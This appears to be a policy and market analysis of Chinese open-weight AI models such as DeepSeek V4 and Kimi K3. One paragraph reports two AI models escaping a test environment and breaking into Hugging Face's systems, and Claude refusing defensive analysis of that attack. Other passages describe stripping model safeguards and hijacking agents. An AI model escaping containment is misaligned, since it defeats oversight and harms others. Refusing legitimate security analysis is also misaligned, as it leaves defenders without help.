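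CAISI also compared ability and cost. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. On the 13 benchmarks that measured performance, one American model did about as well as V3.1 at 35% lower cost on average. This weakens the idea that Chinese models are always cheaper, although the result covers only one American model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", which is a generous description of the American lead in these figures.

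The claim about military use became prominent in June 2025, when a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services. The official said that procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Such records are good evidence that military buyers wanted the models, but not that the company helped them, because anyone can download the weights. The Chinese military had earlier used Meta's Llama in the same way. The official offered no public proof of willing support. *DeepSeek Unmasked* offers even less evidence of it, noting for example that Liang had studied under a professor who worked on drone swarms.

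### Which risks come with the downloaded weights

Many arguments about DeepSeek went wrong because people treated the app and the model as the same thing.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app or API | Weights on a company's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chats stored in China | Yes | No, unless other software sends them there |
| Censorship by the external filter | Yes | No |
| Political bias from training | Yes | Yes, though the company can retrain the model |
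| Jailbreaks and hijacked agents | Yes, with some protection from the filter | Yes, and the company has to add its own protection |
| Use by criminals or armed forces | DeepSeek can close accounts | Nobody can stop it |
| Loss of access | DeepSeek can cut off users or raise prices | The company keeps the version it has, but may not get the next one |

A ban on the app deals well with the first risk in the table, which is also the best documented. A ban on Chinese models in any form, like the one the Select Committee proposed for the federal government, needs a different justification. The best one is probably the models' weak resistance to hijacking, because an agent that reads outside email and has access to internal files can do harm wherever its servers are.

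Restricting American users doesn't stop criminals from using DeepSeek's models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 with a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. No American rule about who may use DeepSeek would have prevented those breaches. Such rules also wouldn't stop criminals from using an American open-weight model that was good enough at hacking, which is a problem for those who want more American open-weight models.

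### OpenAI's change of mind and the AI Action Plan

On 31 January 2025, the day Texas banned the app, a user asked Sam Altman in a Reddit question-and-answer session whether OpenAI would release model weights. Altman replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the change was not the company's highest priority. OpenAI had last released a language model's weights in 2019, with GPT-2.

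In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under a license nearly as permissive as R1's. Both are reasoning models with a mixture-of-experts design, and the smaller one can run on a good laptop. Because OpenAI could not recall the weights after release, its researchers first retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They judged that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

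Altman told reporters that month that if OpenAI had not released such a model, the world would mostly have built on Chinese open-source ones. He said this had weighed heavily in the decision but was not the only reason. Chinese competitors by then included Qwen3 and Kimi K2, so his comment was not about DeepSeek alone. DeepSeek's influence is clearer in his January remark on Reddit, which he made four days after the sell-off. In the same discussion, he conceded that OpenAI's lead would shrink.

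The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models while leaving each developer free to decide whether to release weights. It argued that startups could build on an open model without depending on one supplier, and that businesses with sensitive data could keep it on their own machines. It also argued that open models might become global standards, in which case the United States should want them to be American and to reflect American values. To support open models, the plan proposed making it easier for startups and researchers to get computing power.

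The passage on open models does not mention DeepSeek, but its concern about global standards would have seemed far-fetched when Meta's Llama was the obvious standard and Chinese startups were copying its design. The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the tests of DeepSeek. Official support for open weights predated R1, however, as the Commerce Department under President Biden had advised against restricting them in July 2024.

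### Later American open models

Taboga presents gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as American responses to Chinese open models. That description is right for gpt-oss, but Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024 and Nvidia published a large Nemotron model that June. DeepSeek may have persuaded both companies to invest more in these models, but it can't have been the reason they started. Nvidia also has its own motive, since every company that runs an open model needs chips.

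Some of the newer projects have been explicitly linked to DeepSeek by the people behind them. Misha Laskin, the chief executive of the American startup Reflection AI, called DeepSeek and Qwen a wake-up call when his company raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, names DeepSeek as a motive, according to *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) by Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share open models.

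In November 2025 the American company Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, which Hugging Face described as the leading American open-weight model. Deep Cogito had made it by training DeepSeek-V3 further. A procurement officer who chose it as the best American open model could easily have missed that it was based on a Chinese one.

By November 2026, more American open-weight models were available. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, and Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines. Reflection AI had also released Beam. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that the two House committees looked at.

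### What the download figures measure

In December 2025, Stanford HAI judged that Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with the rest of the world, or even pulled ahead, in capability and adoption. It was less sure that this would last, because the developers' various strategies for earning money from free models were unproven and the Chinese government might not support open releases forever.

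R1 became the most liked model in Hugging Face's history. By January 2026, among models less than a year old, Chinese models had more downloads than those from any other country. Chinese companies also released far more models on the site. Baidu went from none in 2024 to over 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight or nine times as many as before. Alibaba's Qwen has been the most popular base for other developers' models, with more than 113,000 derivatives, more than Meta's and Google's combined (American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*). According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

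Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and then serve millions of customers with it, while an automated test may download the same small model every hour. Likes mostly measure fame. The figures do show which models developers were trying and building on, and the evidence for a Chinese lead there is consistent.

### Usage on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use models from many companies through one interface, counts the tokens those models process. Taboga estimated weekly totals from its data and separated out the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The last column shows the remainder, which is mostly open-weight models.

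| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US labs | Their share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

Use of the four companies' closed models grew nearly forty times, but use of all other models grew more than 200 times, so the four companies' share fell by almost two thirds.

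The timing makes it hard to attribute the decline directly to R1. The American share fell by only two points in the year after R1's release. Nearly all of the drop came in the following six months, when developers had many stronger and cheaper open models and were running more agents. R1 encouraged other Chinese companies to release weights, so it probably contributed indirectly. The last week in the table began four days after Moonshot launched a much-discussed new model, which may have raised the figures for Chinese models slightly.

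OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are developers who want to compare models and switch between them. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, so American closed models look less important than they are. The figures also undercount open models by leaving out companies that run them on their own servers, but the first group is almost certainly much larger.

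A seller's share of tokens also differs from its share of revenue, because closed models cost more per token. Between May and September 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, a seller of closed models with 23% of the tokens would still collect about 71% of the revenue. This is only an illustration, because prices have since changed and some of the other models in the table are closed.

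Some customers have good reasons to pay more. Taboga points out that a bank or hospital needs a supplier that will guarantee how it handles data and accept legal liability, and downloaded weights come with neither assurance. For other customers, the savings matter more. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### The House chairs' report on American companies

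In April 2026 the Republican chairs of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. Bot Mutiny describes the report's three case studies in some detail.

Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public learned of this only when an independent developer recognized the original. DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 running each. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

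Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses Chinese models only through American service providers, which keep the data separate (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had sounded more enthusiastic about Chinese models in October 2025, when he said the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

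Garbarino and Moolenaar compare these models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairs fear a similar dependence on Chinese AI. They note that Chinese developers are losing a lot of money while receiving state funds and subsidized computing. They add that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

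Their own evidence suggests that the comparison is only partly right. DoorDash told them that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. That is far quicker than climbing thousands of phone towers. A model on a company's own servers also keeps working if its developer raises prices or stops releasing weights. The chairs' point about tracing is stronger, because a company can download a model, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone, as happened with Composer 2.

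The committees also warn that other people can remove a model's safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that Zhipu's newest open-weight model refused about 95% of dangerous requests as released, but only 3% to 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400. According to the committees, an American developer found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This danger is serious, but it comes from the weights being public, not from Airbnb's use of them.

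The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models
- a standard for recording where a model comes from, and a list of the AI components in each product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

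The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. They want the government to use American open-weight developers' products and give those developers access to its computing resources. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September. The Trump administration was considering the milder step of requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

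### The case against restrictions

Many of the arguments against restrictions date from the summer of 2026, when officials were discussing much broader bans. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares such a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left Americans with higher prices and less choice while Chinese carmakers took over markets elsewhere. A ban would also invite retaliation and give American developers less reason to improve.

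Brookings and others also had an example of a Chinese model helping with American security. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked Claude to help analyze the attack, but Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards treated studying an attack like carrying one out. The staff finished the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, running on their own machines. An American open model of the same quality would have worked as well, so the example supports open weights in general more than Chinese ones.

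Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whatever its country of origin, with access to the American market for those that pass. China already screens public chatbots in a similar way, for compliance with its censorship rules. Testing models from every country is fairer than banning them by nationality. But a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so a test is useful mainly for controlling what legitimate businesses deploy.

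In an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), American technology companies asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help startups and researchers get computing power. The signers include OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and DoorDash. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. As another Just Security article points out, the letter never mentions China. That let companies with different interests sign it, including some that sell open models in competition with Chinese developers and some that use Chinese models.

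Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a general ban on open weights but wants the government to act against Chinese companies that distill American models. Just Security's first article objects that the allegations remain unproven and that companies should take intellectual property complaints to the US International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports.

These arguments are strongest against a general ban, which Garbarino and Moolenaar did not propose. Under their recommendations, a private company could still use Qwen for customer support if it kept Chinese models out of its federal work and sensitive infrastructure. For those uses, the government can reasonably demand better resistance to hijacking than CAISI found in DeepSeek's models. It's harder to justify excluding every Chinese model from every federal system. Reuters reported in September that a US government website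 was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, which are already public.

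## DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3: two later releases that tested what observers had learned

By the spring of 2026, the American argument over restrictions was mostly about Chinese models newer than R1. Two releases that year are a good test of how far Western expectations had changed since January 2025. DeepSeek's V4, released on 24 April, surprised hardly anyone. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, surprised much of the American industry, although Moonshot had been one of China's leading developers for a year.

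### DeepSeek V4 and a calm market

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. The company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives V4 Pro, the version of V4 most often compared with American models, a score of 52. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 60, and the best models from Google and Anthropic scored 57. Two other Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, scored 54.

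DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, about 59% more than it had charged for R1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* compares the model's cost with that of OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model close enough in ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. DeepSeek therefore still had a price advantage over a similar American model, but it was far smaller than the 27-fold difference between R1 and o1.

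Trivium China wrote that the model "landed flat" after very high expectations. Nvidia's shares rose that day. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought investors had learned from 2025. "The expectation that new players will emerge is now baked into valuations," he said, according to StratNews Global's *No Shock, No Selloff*. Another analyst, Alfredo Montufar-Helu, said the "wow factor" was already priced in and that the important question was whether China could keep advancing with its own chips.

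This is weak evidence that investors had learned anything. V4 was behind the American leaders and two Chinese rivals, so even an investor who remembered nothing of January 2025 had little reason to sell. A better test required a Chinese model close to the frontier. One arrived 12 weeks later, and Su's view of valuations held up poorly.

### Kimi K3's performance, price and reception

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3 and R1. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index and ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 therefore lost to the best American model on about two-thirds of the benchmarks, even though Moonshot had chosen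 them.

Moonshot did not set a low price for K3. Taboga collected the figures below. The third column gives the cost of running each model through every test in the index, which is a better guide than the price per token because some models write much more than others before they answer.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the full index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
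| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the whole set of tests on K3 cost only 29% less. K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete them, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest model in the comparison. A customer who wanted a cheap model and could accept somewhat lower scores had better choices, including one American model.

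The reaction was nonetheless much like that of January 2025. In the Associated Press story *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026), Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena, a platform for evaluating AI systems, said K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year". K3 had just taken first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one DeepSeek had caused, though he thought K3 was a real threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

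Two days after the release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, he wrote that the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap was out of date and that the gap was now close to "a matter of weeks". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was more cautious and thought the gap, which people had put at six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

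Lambert also said K3 differed from R1 because DeepSeek had switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies, while Moonshot had done familiar things well on a larger scale, with better data, algorithms and training environments. That should have made K3 easier to predict. Its predecessor, K2.6, had shared the lead among open-weight models in April, only six points behind GPT-5.5, and in June Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had come within about five points of the best closed model.

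K3 stayed near the top only briefly. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place in the index, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power.

### Taboga's comparison of the two sell-offs

Share prices also fell after K3's release. In an October 2026 paper, Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared this fall with the one after R1. For R1, he measured the change between the closes on 24 and 27 January 2025, and for K3, between the closes on 15 and 17 July 2026. He based these dates on market commentary, which described a delayed reaction to R1 and an almost immediate one to K3.

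| Share or index | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Technology companies worldwide | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| Semiconductor companies worldwide | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
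| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but chipmakers had the largest losses in January 2025, while in July 2026 two Chinese developers that competed directly with Moonshot did.

Taboga argues that investors learned different things from the two models. R1's low reported cost made them doubt future demand for chips. K3 came with no claim about cost and sold at close to frontier prices. From K3, investors mainly learned that there was one more credible supplier, which was worst for companies selling similar products. Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only one that could take images and video as input.

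Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but their shares hardly fell or even rose. Taboga attributes this to what he calls complementary assets, the things besides the model that a company needs to earn money from it, such as data centers, existing customers, other products to build the model into, and contracts that businesses trust. Zhipu and MiniMax had far fewer of these. He concludes that open-weight models move profits between parts of the AI industry rather than destroying them.

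Taboga finds a precedent in open-source software. In the 1990s, established software companies feared that free alternatives would wipe out their profits. But free web servers helped the commercial internet grow, which created demand for paid databases and later for cloud computing. Microsoft went from fighting the free operating system Linux to selling it as a service. Taboga admits that the analogy is imperfect, since a company has to pay for an expensive training run before it can give a model away. The history is also less comforting for companies whose main product became free, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to models much more than Microsoft ever depended on one program.

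The comparison is limited because MiniMax and Zhipu didn't go public until January 2026, so nobody can tell how their shares would have reacted to R1. They might also have fallen heavily, since R1 led several Chinese startups to stop training their own large models. The table therefore shows that chipmakers lost less in 2026, but it can't show that rival Chinese developers lost more.

The windows also differ in length, with one trading day between the closing prices in January 2025 and two in July 2026. Share prices normally move about 1.4 times as far in two days as in one (the square root of two), so a 1.5% fall was somewhat less unusual in July.

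Taboga's explanation does not easily account for Alphabet, which lost more than Nvidia despite having its own chips, a huge number of users and some of the most profitable products in the world. Meta fell by over 5%. Taboga notes that these losses were far smaller than those of Zhipu and MiniMax, but shares in young companies usually move more than shares in giants, whatever the news. Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic, the two big private American developers, fell 5.0% and 1.8%, but they trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where the market may be too thin for the prices to mean much.

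Taboga did not try to separate K3's effect from that of other news. Companies were reporting earnings, as they had been in January 2025, investors were already marking down semiconductor shares in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. As with R1, the falls are not even upper limits on the model's effect.

This matters most for the chipmakers, whose losses in July may have had little to do with Moonshot. The strongest evidence that K3 affected share prices is the fall in Zhipu, a Chinese software company. It lost a third of its value in two days, just after a competitor's model replaced its own at the top of the open-weight rankings, and neither Iran nor a general fall in chip shares explains that loss.

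### Turning scores into months

People who said K3 had cut the gap to weeks, or to three to five months, were converting benchmark scores into time. The usual method is to take a Chinese or open-weight model's score and look up when an American model first had a score at least as high:

gap = date of the model − date when a released American model first reached its score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), for example, measures the gap with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the gap was 64 days. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

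The size of the gap also depends on the date chosen. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October. On that day it was 52 days behind. All three numbers are correct. The gap grows by a day every day and drops when somebody releases a better model, so a writer who measures on release day will find Chinese AI closer than one who measures a month later.

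The method also doesn't measure how far the leader has since advanced. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in December, but a score of 340 or 500 would have produced the same 93-day gap.

By Raschka's calculation, R1 was 130 days behind the American frontier when it came out and K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became available, so K3 was closer by only about five weeks. The R1 figure counts from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The K3 figure is at the lower end of Lambert's range and is hard to reconcile with Fedasiuk's "weeks".

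### Why the estimates disagree

The most striking disagreement is over how far behind V4 was. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb applied the same method to the Intelligence Index and found V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on record for an open-weight model. DeepSeek's own test results also suggested a gap of about two months, but CAISI, the US government's testing center, found a gap of eight months.

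The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. These are some of CAISI's results:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
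| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro is close to the American models on well-known public tests and far behind on the last three, none of which DeepSeek had included in its report. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, but can hardly tune it to questions they have never seen. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before it had the results.

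To combine the results, CAISI used a model from educational testing in which each AI system has an ability and each question has a difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

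This calculation weights the five subject areas equally, so cybersecurity makes up a fifth of the result. Someone choosing a model for science or mathematics could reasonably say that eight months overstates the gap. But the pattern also appears outside CAISI's evaluation. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

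Epoch AI publishes the longest series of estimates, based on an index of many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch separately estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months from January to May 2026, slightly more than the average of three months from 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month gap depends on a generous rule. Every score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as matching an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

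Other conversions of the same data give different results. The average difference between open and closed models was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. In practice, American developers took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The same gap in ability can therefore be four, six, seven or more than eight months of progress, depending on the conversion.

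Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete instead of by test scores. It puts open models 4.4 months behind and estimates that their task length is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would soon catch up, but such trends rarely last, and Mozilla has campaigned for open software for decades.

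All of these estimates leave out unreleased American models. Counting only released models means comparing R1 with o1 instead of the stronger o3, which OpenAI had already announced. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn about this, and Epoch AI notes that companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic's quick release of Opus 5 after K3 led some commentators to suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve, but Taboga found no public evidence of this. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but the estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

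A measured gap also doesn't show how China would do without American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate abilities that Chinese developers built with their own chips, talent and data from those they owe to smuggled chips, distillation or espionage. The distinction matters to them because they want American companies to slow down for safety. If much of China's progress comes from American models, that progress would slow too. But nobody has a good measurement of how much each part contributes, and the companies' complaints about distillation don't provide one.

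### Cybersecurity and the forecast of nine months

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) then notes that Moonshot released K3 ten weeks later, as if K3 had proved him wrong.

A week after Kimi K3's release, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Among other things, the agencies tested whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

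Epoch AI came to a similar conclusion in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. That gap is twice Raschka's figure for general ability and near the bottom of Amodei's range.

In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap may widen, leaving Chinese models up to nine months behind, because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. The Business Times had reported the day before that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. Zhipu's delayed flagship, with about 3 trillion parameters, could slip to early 2027 or later.

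By Raschka's method, the gap will reach nine months on 1 June 2027 if no Chinese developer has released anything better than K3.1 Pro by then, because American models reached that level on 1 September 2026. One company could easily go that long between major releases, but it is less likely that Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi all would, unless the new rules on renting chips affect every one of them at once. A nine-month gap would also be nothing new, since it is only two months longer than Epoch AI's average gap since 2023.

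### How far Western expectations had moved

The best evidence that specialists had changed their minds is that the estimate K3 upset was already much lower than earlier ones. In 2023 and early 2024, two to three years was a respectable estimate of China's lag. By July 2026, Fedasiuk and Lambert both treated six to nine months as the ordinary view. Epoch AI never measured a gap of more than 14 months during this period, so the older estimate was too high even at the time. The newer one was about right on average, but it became too high in mid-2026 because Chinese developers had narrowed the gap somewhat.

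Fedasiuk and Lambert were describing what other specialists thought, and people who write about AI for a living are a small group. The press quotations and share prices of July 2026 cannot show whether the wider public had also changed its mind. That would require a poll with the same question and similar samples before and after January 2025.

Investors seem to have learned something narrower. In 2026 they no longer treated a good Chinese model as a reason to sell Nvidia above all other stocks. But *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that UBS strategist Sunil Tirumalai was still asking "what happens if Chinese AI models become much better – and much cheaper?", a question R1 had already raised.

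*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) suggests that Chinese releases still catch "even seasoned China watchers" off guard because dozens of Chinese companies train competitive models, and many of these companies are known for something else. In the United States, by contrast, three companies compete for the lead. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year its models handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter. Meituan, a food delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, the model was among the three most popular on OpenRouter.

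This explains Meituan better than it explains Moonshot, which Western specialists had been watching since K2. People who followed the rankings in April 2026 had seen Moonshot pass DeepSeek. Many others apparently still expected the next surprise to come from DeepSeek, and were disappointed by V4 and then startled by K3 within three months.
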